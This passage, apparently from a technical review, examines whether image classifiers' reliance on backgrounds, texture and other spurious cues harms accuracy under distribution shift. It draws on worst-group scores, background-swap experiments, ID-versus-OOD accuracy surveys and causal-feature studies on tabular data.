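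CivilComments is the hardest to judge because the spurious cue and the core feature partly share the same words. A model that treats mentions of Muslims as evidence of toxicity will wrongly flag ordinary conversation about religion. But a comment that attacks Muslims usually has to mention them, so a model that ignored such words altogether would miss some of what makes the comment toxic.

### What a worst-group score can say about average harm

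Sagawa and colleagues define the worst case as the lowest accuracy over every possible mixture of the groups, which always equals the accuracy on the worst single group. A score of 57.3% on Waterbirds is therefore the accuracy when every picture shows a waterbird on land. For any other use, the harm depends on how often the background conflicts with the bird. It can be calculated from Kumar's accuracy on each of the four groups by varying that frequency while keeping the accuracies and the proportion of waterbirds fixed.

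| Images with a conflicting background | Ordinary training | Balanced using the blur test | Balanced using true group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as in training | 97.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| 10% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| 20% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| 50%, as in the test set | 85.8% | 88.9% | 92.3% |

Ordinary training gives the best average accuracy until conflicts occur in about 14% of images, nearly three times their share in training. Under a milder shift, either remedy lowers average accuracy, despite gains of more than 20 points in the worst group. Placing a real application in this table requires data on how often the cue fails there, which worst-group scores don't provide.

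Average accuracy can also be misleading, because a model could misclassify every blond man in CelebA and lose less than a percentage point. The worst-group score is the right one for judging whether a system works for a particular group of people.

Even then, worst-group accuracy is incomplete because it doesn't measure how many positive predictions are false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that, on representative datasets, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, measured where that share is lowest. In CelebA, for example, about 2% of the men are blond. Suppose an ordinary model recognizes 47% of the blond men and wrongly labels 1% of the other men blond. About half of the men it labels blond really are. If a rebalanced model recognizes 88% of the blond men and wrongly labels 9% of the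 others blond, its worst-group accuracy is far higher, but only about one in six of the men it labels blond really are.

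## Experiments that remove or swap the background in ImageNet photographs

Researchers chose how often the background would match the bird in Waterbirds, whereas objects and scenes in ImageNet appear together about as often as they did in the photographs people happened to take. Several groups have measured how much networks depend on ImageNet's natural pairings. Most train networks on ordinary photographs and edit only the test images, so they do not control how reliable the background is during training.

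### Nine classes with new backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a dataset called ImageNet-9 by sorting part of ImageNet into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 5,045 training and 450 test images in each. They then used an algorithm to cut out the objects and made edited versions of the images. Some show the object on black, and some show only the background, with copies of a strip of scenery covering the object. Others place the object on the background of another photograph, taken from the same class, a random class, or always the next class in the list. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 in percent. Random guessing would score 11%.

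| Test images | Trained on ImageNet-9 | Trained on four times as many images of the same classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited photographs | 86.0 | 96.3 | 96.2 |
| Background from the same class | 73.8 | 89.9 | 82.3 |
| Background from a random class | 53.6 | 75.6 | 76.3 |
| Background from the next class | 48.8 | 71.2 | – |
| Object on black | 63.2 | 84.1 | – |
| Background only | 40.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |

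Xiao and colleagues measure reliance on backgrounds as the gap in accuracy between images with same-class backgrounds and images with random-class backgrounds. The gap is 20.2 points for a network trained on ImageNet-9, 14.3 for one trained on a version with more images, and 6.0 for one trained on all of ImageNet. Comparing random backgrounds with the unedited photographs would give much larger gaps, but cutting and pasting also lowers accuracy by leaving rough edges and traces of the old scene. Even a background of the right class lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet shrinks the gap so much. In a separate test, training on narrower classes shrank it by only 2.3 points.

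They also trained networks on the edited images to measure roughly how much information each part of a photograph carries. Networks trained and tested on backgrounds alone were 50% accurate, and those trained and tested on objects alone were 84% accurate. In ImageNet-9, unlike in the joined images, the object is by far the better cue, and networks mostly use it. Their accuracy on images with random backgrounds was still 54% to 76%, well above guessing.

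### Help and harm in the same photographs

Xiao and colleagues tested a network on three versions of each test photograph, which were the whole picture, the background alone, and the object in front of a random background. For about 35% of the photographs, the network was right on the whole picture but wrong once the background changed. The background misled the network on only 3%, where it recognized the object in front of a random background but gave the whole picture the label that the original background suggested.

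The 35% figure overestimates how often the scene itself helps. Replacing the original backgrounds with random ones lowered accuracy by 32 points, but replacing them with backgrounds from the right class also lowered it, by about 12 points. More than a third of the apparent need for the background may therefore come from the editing, or from losing details that tied an object to its own scene. Even so, the background in ordinary photographs helped this network several times as often as it misled it.

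The most quoted number in the paper points the other way. For 87.5% of objects, Xiao and colleagues found a background that made a ResNet-50 give the background's label instead of the object's. This is a worst-case search, which nearly always succeeds if it tries enough backgrounds. If each of 3,600 backgrounds (450 from each of the eight other classes) independently had a 0.06% chance of fooling the network on an object, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 88%. Real backgrounds vary much more in how often they fool the network, and the most misleading insect scene made it label up to 52% of other objects as insects. The result is important if an opponent can choose the background, but it is weak evidence of the error rate when nobody does.

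### Why a background is evidence

The background of a photograph is evidence about the object in it, and it should count for more when the object is unclear. Suppose a blurred animal on ice looks three times as likely to be a dog as a seal, and ice appears behind seals 20 times as often as behind dogs. If seals and dogs are equally common in the photographs, and the blur is unrelated to the ice, the odds become 20 to 3 in favor of a seal. Someone who ignored the ice would answer "dog" and usually be wrong. If the animal is in plain view and looks a thousand times as likely to be a dog, the ice reduces the odds only to 50 to 1, and the answer is still "dog". An ideal observer therefore always uses the background, but it seldom changes the answer when the object is clear. In a place where sled dogs are as common on ice as seals, the same observer does badly, but only on unclear pictures.

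*Object Recognition with and without Objects* (Zhu, Xie and Yuille, 2016) compared people and networks on 127 ImageNet classes. People did better than the networks when they could see the object, but much worse when they could see only the background. Combining a network trained on objects with one trained on backgrounds improved recognition.

*Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) describes a method that locates the object, classifies it by itself, and then combines that prediction with one from a standard model given the whole image. This improved accuracy on images like those in the training data without losing robustness when backgrounds changed. If the result holds more widely, developers won't have to discard background information to keep a model robust to background changes.

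Training a network to ignore the background lowers its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with random backgrounds, so that the scene carried no information about the class. It scored 71.5% on random backgrounds, against 53.6% for ordinary training, but only 73.2% on unedited photographs, against 86.0%. As with the Waterbirds remedies, which network is better depends on how often the scene fails to match the object. If edited images with same-class backgrounds represent normal conditions, the ordinary network starts 2.5 points ahead and loses its lead once about 12% of pictures have random backgrounds. If unedited photographs represent normal conditions, and a random background lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by the same 20 points as on edited images, it stays ahead until about 60%. The first estimate favors the network trained on edited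 images, because it is used to the marks that editing leaves, and the second favors the ordinary network, because it is used to unedited photographs, so the real figure probably lies somewhere between.

Training on more ordinary photographs worked better than either. The network trained on four times as many unedited images scored 75.6% on random backgrounds, higher than the network trained on random backgrounds, and lost no accuracy on the originals.

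### More accurate models use backgrounds more and suffer less

A network can be good at classifying images from backgrounds alone and still lose relatively little accuracy when the backgrounds change. Of the five networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on the larger version of ImageNet-9, AlexNet, a 2012 design, was the least accurate on backgrounds alone (41.5%) and VGG16 was the most accurate (45.7%). Yet when random backgrounds replaced same-class ones, AlexNet lost 22.0 points, falling to 54.2%, while VGG16 lost 13.0 points, falling to 78.0%. A researcher who tested these two networks only on backgrounds would have concluded that VGG16, the more robust one, relied more on the shortcut.

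The same pattern held across a wider set of networks trained on all of ImageNet. Those with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on every edited version, including backgrounds alone, but they improved faster on images with swapped backgrounds, so the gap tended to narrow. There were exceptions, such as DPN-92, which had higher ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 (80.0% against 77.6%) but a slightly larger gap (7.8 points against 6.0). Xiao and colleagues concluded that insensitivity to backgrounds need not reduce accuracy. This evidence suggests that networks did not become more accurate by relying more on backgrounds.

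### Adding noise to the object or to its surroundings

Noise can test reliance without moving any object. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes and hired workers to outline the objects. They added random noise to the object alone or to the background alone, at seven strengths, and recorded accuracy in each case. Their score is

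relative foreground sensitivity = (*a*<sub>bg</sub> − *a*<sub>fg</sub>) / (2 min(*ā*, 1 − *ā*))

where *a*<sub>bg</sub> is accuracy with noise in the background, *a*<sub>fg</sub> is accuracy with noise on the object, and *ā* is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average, so fragile and sturdy models are comparable. If a model is right 80% of the time with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, the average is 70%, the largest possible gap is 60 points, and the score is 20/60, or 0.33. A negative score would mean that noise in the background does more damage than noise on the object.

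On average, noise on the object did more damage than noise on the background. Training affected the size of the difference in ways that Moayeri and colleagues did not expect. ResNets with adversarial training had the lowest scores, far below ordinary ResNets, so adversarial training did not solve the problem here or on the joined images. Networks trained to match images with captions, or to match two views of the same image, also relied relatively more on backgrounds than ordinary networks did. Vision transformers became less sensitive to backgrounds as the noise grew stronger, but ResNets did not. These differences were barely visible in accuracy on the clean images, over 90% of which every model classified correctly.

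The results depended heavily on the class of object. Background noise often hurt the recognition of ships more than noise on the ship itself, and maps of influential pixels highlighted water and coastlines. This reliance is real, but because most ships are on water, it does little harm except in unusual photographs, such as one of a ship in dry dock. Moayeri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that removing spurious features can lower accuracy, and call the idea that such features are always harmful "incomplete".

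### Models and tests of 2026

Newer models still lose accuracy when backgrounds are swapped. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) tested three mid-sized image encoders with the same transformer design, pretrained on captioned pictures from the web, by training a simple classifier on their features. Their accuracy was 17.2, 18.1 and 18.7 points lower on images with random backgrounds than on the unedited ImageNet-9 photographs. The better two ResNet-50s in the 2020 study lost about 20 points. The losses in both studies include the damage from cutting and pasting, and the largest current models may do better.

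In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested degrees of mismatch between object and background, rather than sorting backgrounds into matching and random. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with an image-generating model, and inserted objects from other classes. They ranked each insertion by how similarly ten ImageNet classifiers represent the new object's class and the original one. For example, a songbird is a near match for another small bird, and a television is a distant one. Across 35 models, accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the nearest matches to the most distant. A model that scores well on slightly wrong backgrounds can therefore lose accuracy on absurd ones, which are much rarer in natural shifts.

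The decline across the 35 models does not hold for every background. On a minority of them, more often scenes with human objects than scenes of nature, accuracy rose as the match got worse. Measuring the match by word meanings or by a dictionary's hierarchy of categories changed the shape of the curves. Bersch and colleagues also found that six representative networks could name the missing object from the filled-in background in 13.3% of cases on average, where chance is 0.1%. Part of this accuracy may come from the filling, since Xiao and colleagues had avoided such tools for fear that they would, for instance, fill the gap left by an insect on a flower with another insect.

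They also looked inside one vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. In some wrong answers, many patches still indicated the right object, but the final step failed to combine them. Using the patches to re-rank the answers recovered up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop the method. These errors resemble those of the Waterbirds networks that had learned to recognize the bird but gave it too little weight. But most of the extra errors at greater distances came from pictures in which few patches indicated the object, and reweighting cannot fix those.

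Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested whether some combinations of object and background are hard for classifiers in general. Li pasted eight kinds of animals and vehicles onto eight kinds of background and used 20 classifiers to find the assignment of backgrounds to objects that lowered accuracy most. On new photographs, other classifiers averaged 43.7% accuracy with that assignment and 50.3% with random assignments. Two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, accounted for most of the 6.6-point drop. Without the airplane and truck labels, the remaining drop was too uncertain to meet Li's criterion.

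In Li's data, the effect of the background varied widely by class. Compared with a plain gray background, a background of buildings lowered accuracy on airplanes by 51 points, while a background of clouds lowered it by 4. No background changed accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested versions of CLIP on 33,000 images with varied backgrounds and also found that the effect varied by class. Mostly the same classes lost accuracy in each version, although one class lost 80% of its accuracy in one model and 20% in another. An average drop in accuracy therefore describes few classes well.

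Some reliance on backgrounds comes from how a classifier scores its answers, not from a preference for simple cues. A diffusion classifier uses an image-generating model to reconstruct a noisy version of the picture under each possible label, then picks the label with the smallest error summed over all pixels. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found that most of this error lay in the background, even in unaltered images. Large backgrounds dominate the sum because they have more pixels.

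### What an edited photograph leaves out

Edited photographs are good evidence that a classifier relies on the background, because the object stays the same while the scene changes. A changed answer must come from the scene or from the edit, and a careful design can separate the two. Li pasted each object back onto its own photograph and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 in 800. On the new photographs, 6 of the 20 classifiers failed this check, so the marks left by editing can have a substantial effect.

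Photographs with swapped backgrounds are poor evidence of how much relying on the background harms accuracy on natural data. ImageNet-9's random backgrounds put insects and musical instruments in front of every kind of scene equally often, and no camera, country or hospital produces such a mixture. As with worst-group scores, the harm depends on how often the background stops matching the object. For a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, which has a gap of 6.0 points, accuracy would fall by about 0.6 points if a tenth of the pictures in a new setting had random backgrounds. For the one trained only on ImageNet-9, it would fall by about 2 points. Swapping the background also leaves the object unchanged, whereas a real change of place usually alters the light, the distance and the kinds of object too. Edits can therefore overstate the part of a natural shift that comes from the scene and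 miss the rest.

### Unusual backgrounds that nobody edited

Photographs of animals in unexpected places don't have the marks that editing leaves. CounterAnimal, which *SwordBench* (2026) describes, contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the wildlife-sharing app iNaturalist, with one part showing them in their usual surroundings and the other in unusual ones, such as a polar bear on grass. CLIP models did decently on the first part and significantly worse on the second. Among these studies, this is the strongest support for the view that backgrounds do harm in real pictures.

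The photographs in the two parts of CounterAnimal differ in more than their backgrounds. An animal outside its usual surroundings may also be farther from the camera, partly hidden or in an odd posture, which might make it harder for a person to recognize too. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds cannot be the only cause of the CounterAnimal gaps. Collected photographs show real scenes, but researchers cannot hold the object fixed as they can when they edit photographs to create artificial scenes.

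Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, used CIFAR-10 to study natural shifts in which nobody selected images for their backgrounds. They trained groups of networks and measured how uncertain each group was about every test image. Accuracy was 83% on the usual test set and between 57% and 71% on three variants that other researchers had collected. Most of the drop came from images on which the networks were uncertain between several classes. Networks that mistook the background for another class would have been confidently wrong, as they were when they classified airplanes photographed over the sea as ships, but such images were uncommon.

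Many of these confusing images had unusual colors or backgrounds, or lacked typical parts, such as an airplane with no visible wings. The background may therefore still matter in them, because it doesn't provide its usual help when the object is unclear. Şimşek and colleagues sorted the causes by looking at examples and used fairly small networks, so the proportions are approximate. But a network that ignored backgrounds altogether would do no better on images where the background offers no help, so these images call for a different remedy than ones where the background is misleading.

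### Texture, the other natural cue

Researchers have also called texture a shortcut. In 2018 Geirhos and other colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly named the texture, while people mostly named the shape. Many later papers treated texture as a basic bias of such networks.

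Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three flaws in that test. The textures still carried color and pieces of outline, they covered the background as well as the object, and people answered by clicking on silhouette icons. The test also forces a choice between conflicting cues, and the cue that wins may be the more conspicuous one rather than the one a network needs. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 98% after the smoothing and 76% after the shuffling. A ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% after the shuffling, and a CLIP transformer matched people at 76%.

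The comparison between cues is uneven because, by the paper's measures, smoothing left about half of the texture while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The networks may therefore depend on texture more than the 80% suggests. The improvement with better training is more reliable, since every model was tested on the same edits.

Relying less on texture does not always help either. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) found that models that favored shape more were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images, and that neither a shape nor a texture preference reliably predicted how well a model handled other kinds of data. Whether texture is a shortcut depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on aerial and satellite photographs and found that smoothing away texture hurt their performance much more than it hurt that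 of networks trained on everyday pictures, probably because a field or a housing estate seen from above is largely a texture.

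## Surveys of many models: accuracy on familiar and on shifted data

Tests with edited and hand-picked photographs show that classifiers rely on backgrounds, but the researchers chose how often the background would mislead. In surveys of natural shifts, how often it misleads depends on whatever changed between two collections of data. Researchers test hundreds or thousands of models on familiar data and on data from another source, and check whether the same models do best on both. If better models owed their advantage to cues that stop working elsewhere, they should do worse on the shifted data.

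### Plotting one accuracy against the other

Each model is one point on a graph, with its ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and its OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. A model that loses no accuracy under the shift lies on the diagonal. The researchers fit a straight line to the points and report R², which is 1 if every point lies exactly on the line and close to 0 if the line explains almost none of the variation in OOD accuracy.

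Most surveys first stretch the axes, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and a trend that is straight in the middle of an ordinary scale has to bend near the top. The probit scale replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Going from 98% to 99% covers the same distance on this scale as going from 50% to about 61%, which seems fair because the first step halves the errors. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that the linear trends were much more precise on this scale.

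The line also gives researchers a baseline for judging a single model. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data but drops 14 points instead of 5. The paper defines effective robustness as a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

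### Where the points form a line

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, including seven natural shifts. The R² between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNetV2, a test set that some of the same researchers had built earlier using ImageNet's original procedure, was 1.00. It was 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, and 0.95 and 0.83 for frames from two video collections.

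Nearly all the models lost accuracy on ImageNetV2, although people do about equally well on the old and new images. Among the more accurate models, only some of those trained on far more data did clearly better on ImageNetV2 than their accuracy on the original ImageNet predicted, and the gains were about one to two points. The best of them cut the loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Robustness to artificial changes was a poor predictor of robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.24 for blur, noise and similar corruptions and −0.05 for changes designed to fool the model.

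Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on a wider range of shifts. The models included modern networks and much older methods, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbors, which labels an image based on the training images most similar to it.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
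| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, accuracy in the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

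On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time, regularization strength or share of the training images (from 1% to 80%) moved it along the line relating ID to OOD accuracy, but not off it. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for some of these shifts, ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy to within one percentage point for every model that ERM produces.

On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, pretrained networks were further up the same line. On the wildlife photographs, they formed a different line, possibly because ImageNet shows animals from more angles than a fixed camera does.

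### Where the line is weak or missing

The clearest exception among the natural shifts was Camelyon17, where models must detect tumors in images of breast tissue. The shifted images come from a hospital that supplied no training images, and they differ mainly in how the tissue was stained and scanned. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%. The spread remained after averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

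Artificial noise also weakened the linear relationship between models' accuracy on familiar and shifted data on CIFAR-10. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise of equal strength to every pixel, the R² was 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same patterns of variation as the images.

Taori and colleagues tested seven natural shifts, including ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. The line relating the two accuracies therefore bends near the accuracy of the model used to select the photographs.

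How often OOD accuracy rises in a line with ID accuracy depends on which shifts researchers examine. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets from ten image tasks. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks of nine designs, all pretrained on ImageNet. Only some pairs showed a clear rising line. In others, such as Camelyon17, models with almost the same ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracies. In still others, every model failed on the new data, or the two accuracies were unrelated.

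None of the 172 pairs showed a falling trend. Wenzel and colleagues conclude that maximizing ID accuracy is still a good way to improve OOD accuracy, and that ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy best among the measures available without shifted data. Accuracy on a different shifted dataset predicted it better. Other researchers have since found falling trends. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) attributes some of them to noisy data combined with irrelevant features.

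### Models from 2025

Research from 2025 mostly treats the link between accuracy on familiar (ID) and shifted (OOD) data as established and corrects for it. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers on shifts of continuously varying strength and finds that larger models lose less accuracy. Within one family of transformers, however, larger models had slightly lower OOD accuracy than their ID accuracy would predict (a partial correlation of −0.36). The paper attributes the larger models' robustness to their better ID accuracy, not their parameter count. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) makes the same correction for language models. It calls the tendency of better models to do better everywhere trivial and "arguably uninteresting", and removes it before comparing results on different shifted datasets.

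The most recent image models are much more accurate on shifted images than earlier ones. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a network pretrained on unlabeled images. With a simple classifier trained on its features, it beat its predecessor, DINOv2, by 13 points on ObjectNet, 10 on a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet objects and 6 on a set of sketches. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that the older ImageNet shifts have become easier for models trained on huge collections of web images.

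These gains are hard to interpret as evidence about simplicity bias. A model pretrained on the web has probably seen sketches and odd camera angles, so a dataset that was shifted for a 2020 ImageNet model may be fairly familiar to it. The gains do suggest that a larger and more varied training set fixes some of the errors older models made on natural shifts.

### From the rising line to rare harm

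Suppose that an easy cue helps on familiar data but hurts under the shift. The models that rely on it most should then have higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy, so the line relating the two should slope downward. Wenzel and colleagues report that they never saw more accurate models "overfit to 'spurious features' that do not generalize". They suggest that this trade-off may be uncommon unless researchers choose the test set to be adversarial, and they warn against generalizing from such test sets. By this reasoning, planted-shortcut benchmarks do overstate the harm of simplicity bias on natural data.

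The experiments on training time and dataset size add to this evidence. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was far lower after one pass through the data than after full training, presumably because the network learned the background before the bird. If CIFAR-10 networks also began with an easy cue that failed on the rebuilt test sets, their early versions should lie well below the line, but Miller and colleagues tested networks after every pass and found them on the line. The compression theory predicts that a network may change rules as its dataset grows, but networks trained on 1% of CIFAR-10 lay on the same line as those trained on all of it. Either the networks did not change rules, or the cues they gave up were about as reliable on the new images as on the old ones.

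The older methods also weaken the case that simplicity bias causes the drop. Nearest neighbors has no gradual training and lacks the kind of preference for some cues over others that researchers describe in neural networks, but it lies on the same line. If a peculiarity of neural networks caused the drop, methods without it should lose less accuracy from the same starting point.

### What a rising line can hide

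A line fitted to the accuracies of many models describes how the models differ, so it cannot reveal harm that is equal for all of them. Suppose that in 20% of wildlife photographs the animal is unclear and every model relies on the background, which gives the right answer 95% of the time on familiar data and 60% of the time in a new country. In the other 80%, models differ in how well they recognize the animal. A model that recognizes it 80% of the time in both places scores 83% on familiar photographs and 76% on new ones. A model that recognizes it 95% of the time scores 95% and 88%. Every model loses seven percentage points, entirely because of the background, yet the plotted accuracies form a perfectly straight rising line on an ordinary scale and a nearly straight one on the probit scale.

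Better models could even rely on the background more than weaker ones without bending the line downward. If the weaker model used the background in only 10% of photographs, it would score 81.5% on familiar data and 78% on shifted data. The stronger model would then lose twice as much accuracy to the shortcut and still score higher on both.

The four networks that Shah and colleagues trained on joined digits and photographs are another example. Their points on a survey's graph would nearly coincide and show no falling trend, even though each network relied completely on the digit.

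The average losses in the larger survey are large enough that the models could share a substantial harm. The table shows the best, middle and worst of the nine network designs by OOD accuracy, averaged over the datasets that Wenzel and colleagues used.

| Network | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 89.9% | 63.6% | 26.3 points |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 59.3% | 27.7 points |
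| DenseNet169 | 85.5% | 55.7% | 29.8 points |

The design that is most accurate on familiar data also does best on the new data, consistent with the upward trend, but it still misclassifies more than a third of the new images. Some of these errors may come from shortcuts, and others from harder images, unfamiliar kinds of object, or classes that are more common in one place than another. The survey cannot determine how much each cause contributes.

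One of Miller and colleagues' tests separates two of these causes. They applied ImageNet-trained models to CIFAR-10's ten classes without further training, so the models' training did not favor the original test images over the rebuilt ones. Their accuracies formed a separate line, closer to the diagonal but still below it. So part of the usual drop seems to come from what models learn from the CIFAR-10 training set, and part from the new images being harder for the models. The first part may or may not include shortcuts.

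On Camelyon17, by contrast, models with the same ID accuracy can differ by up to 45 points on shifted data. One would expect such a gap if some models had learned features of a hospital's stain and others had not, though Miller and colleagues did not identify the cue. Accuracy on shifted data doesn't fall as ID accuracy rises, but a hospital that picks a model by its ID accuracy could still get one that fails.

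Four of the seven rows in the table of Miller and colleagues' results concern CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and two of those use test sets that researchers rebuilt to match the original as closely as possible. A background that predicts the label in ImageNet probably predicts it almost as well in ImageNetV2. The easy cue therefore probably keeps working under those two shifts, contrary to the harm argument's third claim, and we can learn little from the line about shifts where the cue stops working.

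### Shifts that are aimed and shifts that are not

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why lines appear. Examples of two classes form two round clouds in a space with many dimensions, and a linear classifier separates them. Under the shift, the distance between the centers of the clouds is multiplied by *α*, the spread of each cloud is multiplied by *γ*, and the centers also move a fixed distance in a random direction, opposite for the two classes. They prove that, with high probability,

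probit(OOD accuracy) ≈ (*α*/*γ*) × probit(ID accuracy)

for any linear classifier trained without knowledge of that random direction. The random movement hardly matters because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one the classifier uses. Its likely effect shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions.

For example, suppose the centers end up 30% closer together, the spread of each cloud stays at 1, and the random movement has length 0.5. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy falls to about 81.5%, and one with 99% falls to about 94.8%. The better classifier stays ahead and loses less accuracy. If someone who knows the first classifier instead points the same movement directly against it, its accuracy falls to about 65%. Miller and colleagues note that the trend can break down when an adversary chooses the direction.

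A planted shortcut resembles the aimed shift, since researchers pick a cue that networks are likely to use and then scramble it. A new camera or a new year is not aimed at any model, but it can still happen to change a cue that models rely on, as a new way of staining tissue might. The theorem explains why lines appear when the shift is unrelated to what models have learned, but only data can show how often real shifts are unrelated in this way.

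### Removing the suspect cues from tables of data

Comparing models cannot reveal a bias that they all share, but researchers can also change which cues the models receive. This is easier with tables than with photographs, because each cue has its own column. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, varied the cues in 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had a natural shift, such as a different group of people.

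They used published research to sort the columns. Education and past smoking count as causes of diabetes, and high blood pressure counts as an effect. Obesity is "arguably causal" because it raises the risk of diabetes but treatment can also cause weight gain. In theory, a predictor that uses only the causes should hold up best when conditions change, because causes should produce the outcome in the same way everywhere, while other correlations may vary.

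Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, models that used every column were at least as accurate as models limited to causes, on both familiar and new data, after allowing for statistical error. The drop in accuracy from familiar to new data was significantly smaller with every column in 7 of the 16 tasks. The drop was smaller with causes alone in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where the model mostly predicted the more common outcome.

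Features caused by the outcome can help a model that weighs them against other features, even though they resemble classic spurious features. Nastl and Hardt identified such features in five tasks. Models trained on these features alone were no more accurate on familiar data than always giving the same answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly on new data. But adding these features to the causes of the outcome improved accuracy on new data in all five tasks.

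Part of the result may reflect how few columns the causal models used. For hospital deaths, the strict list had 5 of 7,491 columns, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the models limited to causes often did little more than predict the majority outcome. The longer list of arguable causes is a fairer comparison. In 15 tasks, the drop in accuracy with this list was indistinguishable from the drop with every column, so the extra columns rarely made models more fragile, though they did not make them much more robust either.

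One reason, Nastl and Hardt suggest, is that a new place may have the same kinds of people in different proportions. If the outcome depends on the columns in the same way for each kind, the best predictor in one place is also the best in the other. Causal predictors are guaranteed an advantage only in the worst case, when the other columns may change without limit. In simulations, using the causes alone gave the best accuracy on new data only when the shift was strong. Similarly, the background rule in the cow-and-camel example stayed more accurate until the background became considerably less reliable.

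This evidence is relevant to whether non-causal cues are harmful and how badly they fail, but not to whether networks prefer simple cues. In a table, a blood pressure column is about as easy to read as an education column, whereas in a photo, grass is easier to see than a half-hidden cow. Many of the best methods for tables are also collections of decision trees rather than neural networks.

Nastl and Hardt also tried removing single columns and drawing 500 random subsets of columns for each task. Subsets clearly beat the full set on new data in only one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Those subsets all lacked the column for the skill the question tests, and that skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome.

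## Reanalyses that question the surveys

Wenzel and colleagues compared models on 172 pairs of datasets and found no pair in which higher accuracy on the first dataset went with lower accuracy on the second. They took this as a sign that more accurate models seldom depend on cues that fail elsewhere. Later papers argue that such surveys can miss this dependence. Some attribute the problem to the choice of models or datasets, and one attributes it to averaging accuracy over many different images.

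### Training a more varied set of models

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, re-examined Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumors in images from a new hospital. They started with ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random starting points. They retrained only the last layer of each network, from ten new random starting points and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave them 1,000 ordinary classifiers.

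They also trained 24,000 classifiers with a method that Teney and other colleagues had developed to counter simplicity bias. The method trains 24 last layers at once and adds a penalty to their classification error. The penalty grows when small changes to an image's features would change two classifiers' outputs in the same way. This pushes the classifiers to detect tumors in different ways.

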